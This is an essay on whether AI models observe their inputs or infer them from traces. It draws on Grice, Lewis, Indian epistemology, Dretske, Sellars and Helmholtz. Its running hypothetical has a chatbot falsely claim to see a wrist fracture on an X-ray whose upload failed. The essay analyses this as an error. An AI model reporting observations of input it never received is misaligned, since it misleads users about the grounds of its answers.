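# Whether AI Systems Observe Their Inputs or Infer Them From Traces

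## What the question is and how an input reaches a model

AI models make observation reports, which are statements that they have seen a photograph, read a contract or checked a sensor. In such a report, the model claims both that something is so and that it found this out in a particular way. Philosophers have long tried to separate observing a thing from inferring facts about it, and their distinctions are now relevant to software that can write "I can see" whether or not it has received a picture.

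In a hypothetical case, a woman falls on her outstretched hand, gets an X-ray of her wrist, and attaches the image to a message to a chatbot. She describes the fall and asks which fracture the X-ray shows. The upload fails without an error message, so the model receives only her text. It answers, "I can see a break near the end of the radius, with the fragment tilted slightly backwards."

Models sometimes confidently describe an image that nobody supplied. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) call such a description a "mirage". They measured how often models produce mirages and note that a failed upload can trigger one. They distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model might, for example, add a wrong detail to an image it did receive.

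The exchange about the wrist conflates three questions. The simplest is the factual question of whether the X-ray reached the model. It did not, and anyone with access to the log can confirm this. The log is a record, kept outside the model, of what went in, which tools ran and what they returned.

If the picture had arrived, we could still ask whether the model had perceived the fracture or inferred it from something else. The log can't settle this, because two people could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about what perceiving is.

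Another question is whether the model had warrant, meaning good enough grounds, to write "I can see". This is separate from whether it named the right bone. A break near the end of the radius is a common result of falling on an outstretched hand, and the woman's question assumed that something was broken, so the model's description may be accurate even though its claim to have seen the break is false. It is also possible for the picture to arrive and for the model to write the same sentence it would have written without it, in which case "I can see" still looks unwarranted.

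### The routes into a model

A language model calculates with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the steps. Software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out the same every time that token appears. In each layer, a mechanism called "attention" then adjusts each vector using information from the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" takes up information from "class". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One of these tokens is added to the end of the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text.

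Details of a piece of writing such as handwriting, typeface and stains on the page never reach the model. The spelling inside a token also becomes hard to recover, which is partly why models have had trouble counting letters.

The model's own words, however, are added to its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, defines the window as all the text that a model can refer to while it writes a response, "including the response itself". For a model that takes images, the window also holds image data. In the wrist example, once the sentence about the radius is in the window, every later token depends on it as well as on the woman's question. If she asks how long the bone will take to heal, the model works from a fracture that it introduced itself. The window therefore holds more than the input, if "input" means what someone or something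 outside the model gave it.

Images go through more steps than text, but they also reach the language model as vectors. A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, with a number for each colour channel of each pixel. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design. Software divides the grid into square patches, flattens each patch into a row of numbers and turns that row into a vector. A separate network, the vision encoder, then adjusts the vectors so that each one also reflects the patches around it. Another component, often a small network called the projector, converts the results into vectors of the size that the language model uses for text.

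According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, uses pictures of 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder produces one vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors compresses the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 "visual tokens", each corresponding to a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

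The visual tokens and the text tokens then form a single sequence, which in the typical layout that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes has the image in front. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement as a formula. Slightly simplified, for an image x, a question q and an answer a, it is:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | P(E(x)), emb(q))

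Here E is the vision encoder, P the projector, emb(q) the vectors for the question's tokens, and f the language model, which treats the converted patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Lee and his co-workers used this method to add vision to GLM-5.2, which cannot take images natively. They trained a projector of about 50 million weights and left the language model's 743 billion weights unchanged. Whether a model is "text-only" therefore depends partly on which components have been attached to it.

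The formula also explains the failed upload. Without an image, the term P(E(x)) is missing and the model computes f(a | emb(q)), which still yields probabilities for answers. Nothing in this calculation stops the model from answering, and training may not teach it to stop either. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) hypothesizes that models fill in the image from the question because their training data never include questions with missing images.

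Whether converting pixels to vectors counts as seeing is a separate question. *Images and vision*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes vision as a model's ability to "see" and understand images, with the quotation marks around "see" in the original.

Agents, which are models that act through other software, can also receive input through tool calls. A tool call is a model's request for an outside program to do something, such as open a file, run a search or read a sensor. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer first gives the model a description of each tool and the required format for requests. The model writes a request in that format, and an outside program carries it out and sends back a result. The result joins the conversation, and the model continues writing. This process can repeat many times before the user gets an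 answer.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a worked example about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you" and issues a request that names the city and asks for Celsius. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The program then runs and returns "15 degrees". This is all the model receives about the weather, and it has to get the unit from its own request. A result can also be an image, a document, an error message or nothing at all. The model never receives the code behind the tool, so a program that repeated yesterday's reading would give it the same input as one that had just read a thermometer.

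What a model learned in training is stored in its weights and is not an input. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns one sequence into the next, and in ordinary use they stay the same between conversations. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* uses the term "parametric memory" for the facts that a model can recite from its weights, and explains them as a side effect of learning to predict text. The model that answered the woman knew from training which wrist bone tends to break in which fall, and how radiologists phrase it. That knowledge can make an answer about her wrist more likely to be true, but it came from writing about other people.

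A model's weights can also encode what an observation looks like. To make tool use more reliable, Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, including those for shell commands and file editing. A model trained this way presumably also has a good idea of what a typical result looks like, whether or not it has received one.

### The object and the input that stands for it

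The object of a report is what the report is about, and the input is what the model receives for that particular answer. With the weather tool, the object is the air over a city and the input is ten characters. The object also depends on the wording. "I can see the X-ray" is about a picture, while "I can see the fracture" is about a bone in someone's arm. If the upload had worked, both sentences would have been based on the same input, but a person could reasonably accept the first and not the second.

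Users mostly see the file they attached, not the input the model receives, and the same file icon can stand for quite different inputs. When someone sends Claude a PDF, the system turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text with it (Anthropic, *PDF support*). In the chat application, this holds only for PDFs of up to 100 pages. Claude gets only the text of PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, and of Word files and other non-PDF documents of any length (Anthropic, *Upload files to Claude*). If someone adds a one-page appendix to a 100-page company report, Claude no longer receives the charts, though it could write "I have read your report" in either case.

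Other products can also fail to pass parts of a file to the model. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* warns that users may be able to attach or preview a recording that the model cannot transcribe, and that pictures in a document may be left out if the user stores it in a project instead of attaching it to the chat. Scanned pages can be lost entirely, because software that reads only a PDF's text layer finds no text on them. Nous Research's *Document Extraction*, which covers the file reader of the company's Hermes agent, says such pages "silently convert to nothing". That reader adds a warning when more than a fifth of the document, or at least ten pages, yields no text. A 100-page contract with nine scanned pages of signed amendments would therefore reach the model without the amendments and without a warning.

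Even when an image upload succeeds, the model receives a processed version of the file. Anthropic's *Vision* describes how this works for Claude, which divides images into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. An X-ray of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels takes 3,888 patches, which newer models accept at full size. For older models, the system first shrinks the image to 1,269 by 952 pixels, about 40 per cent of the original pixel count, and a hairline crack could plausibly disappear. Claude doesn't receive the file's metadata, so it can't see a date recorded only there. It receives only the first frame of an animated image.

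### Smoke and fire

A walker sees smoke rising behind a ridge and concludes that there is a fire on the other side. The smoke is a trace of the fire, meaning something the fire caused that she can use to work out facts about it, such as where it is and perhaps how big. The fact that smoke is rising there is a sign of fire, meaning a fact from which one can infer another fact. If she climbs the ridge and sees the flames, she no longer needs to infer the fire from the smoke.

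A trace is a thing in the world that exists whether or not anyone interprets it. A sign is a fact that somebody can reason from. The two often occur together, but some signs involve no trace of what they indicate. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of tomorrow's storm, which has not caused anything yet.

An X-ray picture is a trace of a bone, and so is a radiologist's letter describing the picture, although the letter also depends on the radiologist's judgement. With the upload gone, the model had neither the picture nor a letter. The user's question was still a weak sign of a fracture, because people who ask which fracture they have often have one, but people with sprains ask the same thing.

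Vo writes that behind any scene there is some state of the world, Z, and that images, captions and sounds all arise from Z. A photograph and its caption are therefore both traces by the definition above, and neither is the scene itself. A model that has only traces may still have observed something, since the light that reaches the walker's eye from the flames is also something the fire caused. If anyone can observe a fire, some of its effects must connect an observer to it in a way that others do not, and the dispute is over which ones do and why.

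### Two meanings of "inference"

The word "inference" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output, with the weights held fixed. In philosophy, to infer is to draw a conclusion from a premise, as the walker does when she sees smoke and concludes there is a fire. Millière and Buckner use both senses in consecutive paragraphs without pointing this out. They mention "inference strategies", which are ways of running a model, then describe the fallacy of "inferring" from how developers train language models that the models only predict tokens.

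Engineers call running a model "inference", while philosophers use the word for drawing a conclusion from a premise, as the walker does. Confusing the two senses produces the bad argument that models never observe anything, because all their answers come from inference and what is inferred is not observed. The first premise is true only in the engineers' sense, and the second is plausible only in the philosophers' sense. In the engineers' sense, inference happens whether or not the X-ray arrives, so the word cannot distinguish the two cases. That usage also leaves open whether a model that receives the X-ray draws a conclusion from a premise as the walker does. It is safer to call what engineers mean "running the model" and keep "inference" for the step from smoke to fire.

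## Observation as dependence on the object

According to the causal theory of perception, the walker who looks at the flames sees the fire because the fire causes, in the right way, how things look to her. The difficulty is defining "the right way".

### Grice's clock

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, argues for the theory with two imagined cases. In the first, it looks to a man as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one, in plain view. However, an expert is producing this impression by stimulating the man's cortex, and the man would keep having it if someone took the clock away. Grice thinks we would be inclined to say that the man doesn't see the clock, because it plays no part in producing his impression. In the second case, a mirror stands between a person and a pillar and reflects another pillar just like the first. The person sees the reflected pillar and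 not the hidden one, even though he is right that a pillar of that kind stands straight ahead.

The chatbot that described the woman's wrist without receiving her X-ray is in much the same position as the man with the clock. Its description may match the bone, but the X-ray had no part in producing it.

An object can also help cause our impressions without our seeing it. The man's own eyes help cause the way the shelf looks to him, but he doesn't see them. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that perhaps we see only causes whose changes would alter some of our visual impressions but not all of them. This would exclude the man's eyes, since a change in them would alter everything he sees, but not the clock. Grice replies with a case in which someone sees several objects on a dark night, each lit by a different torch. Changing one torch alters how only one object looks, but the person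 can see that object even if the torch is hidden.

Grice therefore points to examples instead of giving a formula. He says we see an object if it causes our impressions in the same kind of way that a hand held up in good light makes it look to its owner as if a hand is there. He leaves it to specialists to find out what that way is. He keeps light waves out of the definition because people can use the word "see" well without knowing about them. For a creature with unusual sense organs, he says, we might want a specialist to compare them with the human eye. Engineers could make that comparison for a vision encoder, but Grice gives no rule for how similar the two would have to be.

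His account of how to defend a claim to perceive something is easier to apply. If the claim needs defending, one must show that the person's impressions can't be explained without the object. If we substitute the chatbot's sentence about the radius for an impression, the chatbot's claim to have seen the X-ray fails, because the woman's question and the model's training are enough to explain the sentence.

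Grice also uses "observe" more strictly than "see". Someone who saw a speck on the horizon that was in fact a battleship has, in some contexts, seen a battleship, but he hasn't observed one unless he recognised it as one. By this standard, a model that receives an X-ray and fails to identify the break hasn't observed the break, whatever happened in its encoder.

### Lewis's condition

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1980) tries to describe in general terms how a scene must cause a visual experience for someone to count as seeing. He starts from the simple proposal that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. The content of an experience is roughly what it would lead almost anyone to believe, and the experience matches the scene to the extent that this content is correct.

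The proposal fails in cases of what Lewis calls veridical hallucination, where the scene causes an experience that matches it only by luck. In one of his cases, a wizard casts a spell that makes a man hallucinate at random, and the man happens to hallucinate the scene in front of him. In another, a blind man wears a light meter connected to electrodes in his brain. Whenever the scene is bright enough, the electrodes give him an experience of a certain landscape, and by chance he is facing just such a landscape.

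Lewis thinks a strange route from scene to experience doesn't by itself rule out seeing. A prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes takes such a route, and he has no doubt that the blind will see once these devices work well. He admits that a device may seem more convincing if it shares no machinery with ordinary hallucination, but he thinks this is only because it would then resemble a natural eye more closely, which shouldn't matter. A vision-language model writes its descriptions by the same token-by-token process whether or not it has received a picture. If Lewis is right, this shared process alone doesn't show that the model can't see.

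He also denies that the route has to work often. If a prosthetic eye has a loose wire that touches its contact only once, the wearer sees on that one occasion. By the same reasoning, a model can observe a picture delivered by an upload process that usually fails.

According to Lewis, the wizard and the light meter lack a pattern of counterfactual dependence, in which different scenes would have caused correspondingly different experiences. He holds that when a scene causes a matching experience, the person sees if and only if the experience is part of a suitable pattern of this kind.

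He then specifies which patterns are suitable. Write E(s) for the experience that a scene s would cause. There must be a large class of possible scenes, which splits into many subclasses with no overlaps and nothing left over, such that:

- for every scene s in the class, E(s) closely matches s;
- for any scenes s and t in different subclasses, E(s) ≠ E(t).

The range of the pattern is the size of the class, and its fineness is the number of subclasses. Without range, a match could be a fluke. But the range can have gaps, as long as the actual scene doesn't fall into one. Lewis imagines a man who can't stand the sight of Martians and has himself hypnotised to seem to see a black cat whenever he meets one. He still sees perfectly well when there are no Martians around.

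Lewis describes seeing as "a capacity to discriminate", so it matters how finely an experience depends on the scene. An experience with almost no content can match many scenes without distinguishing between them. In a pitch-dark room, the little content a person's visual experience has is correct, but it would be the same whether the room held a piano or a tiger.

Suppose one model labels X-rays of wrists only "broken" or "not broken". Even if it is always right, it sorts them into just two groups. Another model also labels each break with one of ten sites and one of three directions of tilt, so it sorts the X-rays into 31 groups, counting the intact wrists. Both may correctly label the same X-ray "broken", but the more detailed model has a better claim to have seen the fracture. Range, fineness and closeness of match all come in degrees, so Lewis accepts borderline cases, such as partial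 blindness or a crude prosthetic eye.

### From scenes to inputs

Lewis's condition is about visual experience, and it is controversial whether models have any. We can still apply the condition to models by replacing the experience with the model's answer. The condition then becomes one on input dependence, the degree to which a model's answer would have been different had the input been different.

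An answer can depend on the input without depending on the object. Suppose the woman's clinic sends her another patient's X-ray by mistake, and she uploads it. The model's answer may follow every detail of the picture and still not depend at all on her wrist. Dependence on the picture is enough for the model to say correctly "I can see the X-ray", but "I can see your fracture" is correct only if the picture also depends on her bone.

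The dependence must also run from the object to the answer. Lewis describes a man who hallucinates at random while a computer monitors his brain, predicts each hallucination, and projects a matching scene onto a screen in front of him. His experience always matches the screen, but he doesn't see the screen, because both are effects of his earlier brain states. We can say "if the screen had been different, his experience would have been different", but only by reasoning backwards from the screen to the brain state that must have produced it. Lewis calls this "backtracking" and doesn't count it as dependence.

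The failed upload is similar. The woman's fall caused both her fracture and her message. If she had broken a different bone, she would probably have fallen differently, described the fall differently and received a different answer. The answer is therefore correlated with the fracture, although no picture of the fracture contributed to it. *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception* accepts that perception can't rest on spurious correlations, but argues that a common cause can produce a genuine, lawful correlation. Even on that view, the case for saying that the chatbot perceives the fracture is weak, because the same fall can break different bones or none.

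### The censor

In Lewis's hardest case, the person's eyes work normally and the scene causes a matching experience in the usual way. But a censor is standing by who would have produced the same experience by other means if the scene had been different. The censor does nothing, because the scene happens to produce the experience the censor wants.

Under Lewis's condition, the person does not see, because no change in the scene would have changed the experience. The natural objection is that the censor never acts. Removing the censor would change nothing that actually happens between the scene and the experience, so it seems odd that a merely possible intervention could make someone blind.

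Lewis replies that the censor's idleness is part of how the experience comes about. The censor would have acted if the scene had been different, so we can't assume it would have stayed idle when we ask what would have happened. His decisive point is that the person can't tell one scene from another by sight, so the match between experience and scene is as lucky as it was with the wizard.

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, calls this verdict "wrong" and says that most of the people he consulted agreed with him. "Bruce Le Catt" was a pseudonym of Lewis himself. The paper keeps most of the original theory and repairs it with the idea of stepwise dependence. Suppose the person is looking at a red door. The door causes a signal in the optic nerve, and the signal causes an experience of red. Three things are then true:

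- If the door had been blue, the nerve would have carried a different signal.
- If the nerve had carried that different signal while the door was still red, the person would have had an experience of blue, because the censor had already checked the door and stood down.
- If the door had been blue, the person would still have had an experience of red, because the censor would have intervened.

Each step depends on the one before, although the last doesn't depend on the first. Under the revised condition, stepwise dependence is enough for seeing, so the person sees the door. The wizard's victim still doesn't see, because his hallucination lacks even this kind of dependence.

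A faulty chat product could work like the censor. Suppose a second program checks each incoming X-ray. If the X-ray shows a broken radius, the program does nothing and the user receives the model's answer. Otherwise, the program replaces the model's answer with "broken radius". When an X-ray does show a broken radius and the model identifies it, Le Catt would presumably count this as observation, and it's hard to disagree. But the user would have received the same words about any X-ray, so they give her no evidence about her wrist. The censor case is difficult partly because a system can see something even when no one should rely on its report.

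The repair also requires the censor to be separate from the mechanism that produces the experience. Le Catt says that if the censor is built into that mechanism, neither intuition nor the revised condition clearly settles the case. A model's tendency to answer "radius" after a description of such a fall is stored in the same weights that process the picture, so the model may have no separate censor that could be called inactive.

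Philosophers' intuitions about such cases may not be widely shared, either. In *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016) gave versions of Grice's stories to people without formal training in philosophy and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that they would see the object. Mean agreement was 2.1 for the pillar behind the mirror but 4.4 for the clock, where nothing blocks the view. A quarter of participants gave the clock the lowest score, and 15 per cent gave it the highest. Stating outright that the experience would have been the same without the object made no significant difference. The sample was small. Of the 140 people who completed the survey, the researchers analysed 68, nearly all of them students, after excluding many who had failed comprehension questions. Still, the results suggest that some people would accept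 "I can see it" where Grice and Lewis would not.

### The same answer without the picture

Lewis's condition suggests an argument about models that would have given their answers anyway:

1. The model received a picture and correctly answered a question about it.
2. If the picture had been missing, the model would have given the same answer.
3. If the model would have given the same answer without the picture, its answer did not depend on the picture.
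4. If its answer did not depend on the picture, the model did not observe the picture.
5. Therefore, the model did not observe the picture.

Whether a model would have given the same answer is often a matter of probability, because the software may pick among the possible next tokens at random. Suppose a model answers "radius" 70 per cent of the time without the X-ray and 98 per cent of the time with it. The X-ray makes that answer more likely, even though in any single conversation the model would probably have said "radius" without it. Premise 2 therefore requires comparing probabilities, which takes more than one run.

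A model's answer can depend on a picture even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Lewis's pattern concerns what would happen if the scene were different, and he notes that this doesn't generally determine what would happen if the scene were absent. Four imaginary models illustrate this. Each receives an X-ray of a broken radius, and we ask what it would have said if given an X-ray of a broken scaphoid (a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist) or no X-ray at all.

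| Model | Broken radius | Broken scaphoid | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the picture, declines without one | "Radius" | "Scaphoid" | "No image" |
| Uses the picture, guesses without one | "Radius" | "Scaphoid" | "Radius" |
| Ignores what the picture shows, declines without one | "Radius" | "Radius" | "No image" |
| Ignores the picture entirely | "Radius" | "Radius" | "Radius" |

The model that guesses without a picture satisfies premise 2, yet its answers change with the pictures it receives. The fact that it would have guessed the same answer is a poor reason to deny that it observed the X-ray. The model that ignores what the picture shows but declines to answer without one is more like the man with the light meter. Its answer depends on whether a picture arrives, but not on anything in the picture. Taking the picture away would change its response and wrongly suggest that it had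 observed the picture. Only swapping the picture for a different one would reveal that it hadn't. Premise 3 is much more plausible if it says "whichever picture it had received" instead of "without the picture".

Premise 4 gives a doubtful result when either of two sources would be enough for a correct answer. Suppose the woman attaches both her X-ray and a radiologist's letter identifying the broken bone as the radius, and the model would have answered "radius" from either one alone. Swapping the X-ray for another would not change the answer, because the letter is still there. Changing the letter would not change it either, if the model then relies on the X-ray instead. Premise 4 therefore implies that the model observed neither, even though its answer may have come entirely from them.

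A human doctor could also read the letter, look at the X-ray and see the break, but give the same diagnosis she would have given without opening the image. She would still have seen the break, because her visual experience depended on the X-ray even though her diagnosis didn't. Lewis's condition is about the experience, and premise 4 replaces it with a single answer. One way to make up for this is to ask the model about details the letter doesn't mention, such as how far the fragment has shifted. If none of its possible answers would have depended on the picture, there is little reason left to think it observed the picture. Even then, Lewis's text doesn't strictly rule out that it did, because he leaves open whether someone could see without visual experience, and the negative half of his condition applies only when the scene causes a matching experience.

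Dependence can also be partial. Suppose a model receives a photograph of three green apples and writes "three green apples". It would have written "three red apples" if the apples had been red, but it would still have written "three green apples" if there had been five green ones. The model took the colour from the picture and the number, perhaps, from a guess about what photographs of apples usually show. It is therefore better to ask whether the model observed each feature than whether it observed the picture. There is good reason to say it saw that the apples are green but little reason to say it saw that there are three, even though both parts of its answer are true.

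The argument is therefore more convincing when it is limited to warrant and to particular features. If a model would have given the same answer about a feature whatever the picture showed, the answer alone is no reason to believe that the model observed that feature. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the picture by swapping or editing pictures, without first settling whether the model has experiences.

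### Thermostats and letters

Dependence is also too weak a condition for observation. A digital thermostat that registers temperatures from 5 to 35 degrees in steps of a tenth of a degree has 301 possible readings. Each reading closely matches the room temperature that produces it, and different temperatures produce different readings. If we replace "experience" with "reading" in Lewis's condition, the thermostat satisfies it over a wide range and in fine detail, but few people would say that the thermostat has observed that the room is cold.

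Lewis avoids this result because he requires a visual experience, which he defines partly by its role in producing beliefs. Someone who drops that requirement so that the condition can apply to models must also include the thermostat or find another way to exclude it. One option is to require that the object change how the system is disposed to act. *Perceptual causality problems reflexively resolved* (2005) proposes that a perceived object causes the perceiver to acquire dispositions towards that same object. But a thermostat seems to pass this test too, since a low reading makes it switch on the heating in the room it measured. Colin McGinn writes in *Causality and Perception* that nobody has managed to make the causal condition on seeing sufficient.

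Reading a reliable description also satisfies the modified condition. If the woman had broken her scaphoid, a careful radiologist would have written a different letter, and its readers would have formed a different belief. The letter could describe the position and angle of the break more precisely than most people could judge them from the X-ray. But the reader still wouldn't have seen the fracture. In Lewis's terms, the reader's visual experience is of a page of writing and doesn't match a broken bone. Lewis mentions people whose experiences systematically fail to match the scene but who know how to infer facts about it, and says it isn't clear to him whether they see.

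A model has no obvious equivalent of the difference between seeing a page and seeing a bone. A text-only model with the letter and a vision-language model with the X-ray could give the same answers about the woman's wrist, and those answers could depend equally on the bone. If only one of them has observed the fracture, something other than the degree of dependence must explain why.

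## How perceiving differs from inferring from a sign

One plausible explanation is that the reader of the letter has to infer that the bone is broken, whereas the walker who looks at the flames doesn't need to infer that there is a fire. Indian philosophers drew this distinction some fifteen centuries ago, and their stock example of a sign was smoke on a hill.

### Two means of knowledge

Classical Indian philosophers judged a belief largely by its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* explains that they called a process that generates knowledge a *pramāṇa*, and that their main candidates were perception, inference and testimony. Dignāga, a Buddhist logician of the late fifth and early sixth centuries, accepted only perception and inference. Samye Institute's *The Two Pramāṇas* reports his reasoning that there are two kinds of object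 to know, particulars and universals, so there must be two means of knowing. For example, this fire is a particular, and what all fires have in common is a universal.

For Dignāga, perception involves no concepts. It gives a person the bare features of a particular thing, which words can't capture, and mistakes arise only when she interprets them. Inference involves concepts and relies on a sign that must meet three conditions. For smoke to be a sign of fire on a hill, there must be smoke on that hill, smoke must also occur somewhere else that has fire, such as a kitchen, and it must not occur where there is no fire, such as on a lake. By this standard, the woman's fall is not a proper sign of a broken radius. She did fall on her outstretched hand, as did many people with a broken radius, but the fall fails the third condition because many people who fell the same way only sprained a wrist.

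Dignāga treats learning from an authority as a kind of inference, so a model that relies on the radiologist's letter infers that the bone is broken. His account is harder to apply to a model that receives the X-ray. The sentence "The radius is broken" uses concepts, so it goes beyond perception, whether a person or a model writes it. We can only ask whether a wordless perception came before it. In a vision-language model, the closest equivalent to that perception is the output of the vision encoder, but Dignāga was describing a kind of awareness, and people disagree about whether models are aware.

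The rival Nyāya school counted more ordinary observation reports as reports of perception. Its founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, defines perception as cognition that arises from contact between a sense and its object and is free of error and doubt. Later Nyāya philosophers held that a person can perceive that an animal is a cow, and not just its bare features. They also treated testimony as a separate means of knowledge, so someone who reads the letter learns of the fracture by testimony rather than by perception or inference. On this view, the letter differs from the X-ray even if answers based on them depend equally on the bone. But to say that a model perceives the fracture, a Nyāya philosopher would have to accept that an encoder is a sense and that a digital picture puts the encoder in contact with the bone.

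### The gauge and the tank

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), distinguished seeing a thing, which requires no beliefs about it, from seeing that something is true of it. *Ignorance, Blindness, and How to Tell Them Apart*, a thesis that follows Dretske, describes the first kind, "simple" seeing, as telling particular things apart by sensory means. Grice's observer, to whom a battleship looked like a speck on the horizon, saw the battleship in this sense but didn't see that it was a battleship.

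Dretske then divided "seeing that" into two kinds. In primary seeing, a person sees that something is so by seeing the thing itself, as when she looks at a kettle and sees that it is boiling. Roughly, the kettle must be boiling, she must see it, it must look to her in a way it wouldn't if it weren't boiling, and she must believe that it is boiling because it looks that way. In secondary seeing, she sees that something is so by seeing something else. For example, a driver doesn't see the fuel tank, but she sees that it is empty by seeing that the needle on the gauge points to E.

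Secondary seeing requires a reliable connection between the two things. If the needle is stuck at E and the tank happens to be empty, the driver's belief is true, but she hasn't seen that the tank is empty, because the needle would have pointed to E anyway. Similarly, a model that receives "15 degrees" from the weather tool can at best "see" the temperature in the secondary sense. If the tool is repeating yesterday's reading, the model can't "see" today's temperature even in that sense, though it may also be 15 degrees.

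The driver also relies on a belief that connects the gauge to the tank, so secondary seeing closely resembles inference from a sign. A doctor's X-ray is related to the bone as the gauge is to the tank, so she too sees that the bone is broken only in the secondary sense. Because both kinds of seeing start with simple seeing, anyone who denies that an X-ray can look any way to a model will deny that the model sees in either sense.

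### The parrot

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars proposed that an observation report combines two abilities. The speaker must respond reliably to what is there and be able to take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. This account, which Robert Brandom sets out in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, doesn't start from how things look.

Brandom illustrates the difference with a parrot. Suppose someone trains it to make the noise "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a competent English speaker would say so. The parrot is as reliable as the speaker, but it hasn't reported anything, because it doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". We could use the noise as evidence that something red is nearby, just as we use a measuring instrument, but it means nothing to the parrot.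 Thermostats were a problem for the modified version of Lewis's condition because they satisfied it, but Brandom excludes them for the same reason as the parrot.

Brandom thinks children move gradually from the parrot's position to the speaker's. If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire", adults generally don't treat it as a claim. If a five-year-old says it, they ask how she knows and what they should do. He sees no sharp natural boundary between the two positions. How much understanding is enough depends on when other people are prepared to hold the speaker responsible, much as a community decides how old someone must be to sign a mortgage.

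A report can use concepts that are linked by inference without being inferred itself. A trained physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails, and reports a mu-meson (now usually called a muon). If someone challenges her, she may point to the hooked trail and argue from it to the particle. But Brandom denies that her original report must have come from this argument. With enough training she responds to the particle directly, and if she is reliable and correct, she sees the particle.

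A language model is nearly the reverse of the parrot. It can usually write out what follows from "The radius is broken" and what would count against that claim, even when it has received no X-ray. When the upload fails, the model lacks a reliable response to the wrist. When the upload succeeds, it may have both abilities, although it is unclear whether the model can take responsibility for its claim or only the people who run it can. According to deVries and Coates, Sellars also requires the speaker to know that the report is a reliable symptom of what it reports. A model that could not tell whether it had received a picture would fail this requirement even if its description were correct.

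Sellars's account also explains why a mirage is still an error when it is worded cautiously. In one of his examples, John, who works in a tie shop, learns that electric light makes some blue ties look green to him. He still feels inclined to call such a tie green, but now says only that it "looks green". He has withheld the claim about its colour, but he is still claiming that there is a tie. Likewise, a model that writes "The X-ray appears to show a break" withholds only the claim about the break. It still claims that there is an X-ray, which is false if the upload failed.

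The account may wrongly count reading a letter as observing what the letter describes. Brandom says that, in Sellars's sense, a person can hear what someone means as well as the noises they make. An experienced doctor might go straight from the radiologist's letter to "The scaphoid is broken", with no more reasoning than the physicist uses. Her response would be reliable and she could defend it, so she would seem to meet both conditions for observing the fracture. Excluding this case would require a further condition or a separate category for testimony, such as Nyāya has.

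### The claim that all perception is inference

All these accounts assume that some knowledge comes without inference. Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, thought that even ordinary seeing involves inferences we don't notice. In *The Facts of Perception*, an 1878 speech, he pointed out that light, an electric current or a blow to the eyeball can each produce a sensation of light, and that different mixtures of coloured light can produce the same sensation of white. He concluded that sensations are "signs, not images" of their causes. A sign doesn't have to resemble what it stands for; it only has to recur when the same object appears under the same conditions.

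If sensations are signs, the perceiver must somehow get from them to objects. Helmholtz called this process "unconscious inference", though he later acknowledged problems with the term. He compared depth perception to shaving in front of a mirror, which people can learn only by finding out how their movements change what they see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*, his rival Ewald Hering thought that depth perception was innate and automatic, and that we have direct access to real objects.

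The same article traces a line from Helmholtz to predictive processing, the theory that the brain uses a model of the world to predict what its senses will deliver. In "The Helmholtz Machine" (1995), a founding paper of this approach, Peter Dayan and colleagues describe the human perceptual system as a statistical engine that infers "the probable causes of sensory input". The underlying mathematics is Bayes's rule. For a cause c and a sensory input s:

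p(c | s) = p(s | c) × p(c) / p(s)

The probability of a cause given the input depends on how well the cause would explain the input and on how likely the cause was beforehand. Suppose a certain faint line shows up on 80 per cent of X-rays of broken wrists and 10 per cent of X-rays of sound ones. In a clinic where half the patients have a break, a patient whose X-ray shows the line has an 89 per cent chance of a break. In a clinic where only a tenth have one, the chance is 47 per cent. The Helmholtz machine includes a network trained to go from the input to its probable causes in one pass, without explicitly working through these steps. If human vision works at all like this, the walker infers that there is a fire even when she is looking at the flames.

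The American psychologist James J. Gibson rejected this approach. He argued that the light reaching a moving observer contains enough information about the surroundings that people need only pick it up, without memory or inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981) that this explanation is empty unless Gibson limits what people can pick up. Otherwise we could say that someone recognises a shoe by picking up its property of being a shoe, or that the art historian Bernard Berenson recognised a Leonardo by picking up its property of being by Leonardo.

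Fodor and Pylyshyn then ask what vision responds to. Light contains information about a room, in Gibson's sense, only because the two are correlated, and the correlation holds equally in both directions. To find out which of them the eye responds to, we have to separate them. People still seem to see an object when a hologram reproduces its light without the object being there. If the lamp is switched off, the object is still there but people see nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that vision directly detects certain properties of the light, and that people must infer everything about the room from what they know of the correlation. Their example is a bird that flies into a window. A person can recognise the window from the same light because people know more about windows.

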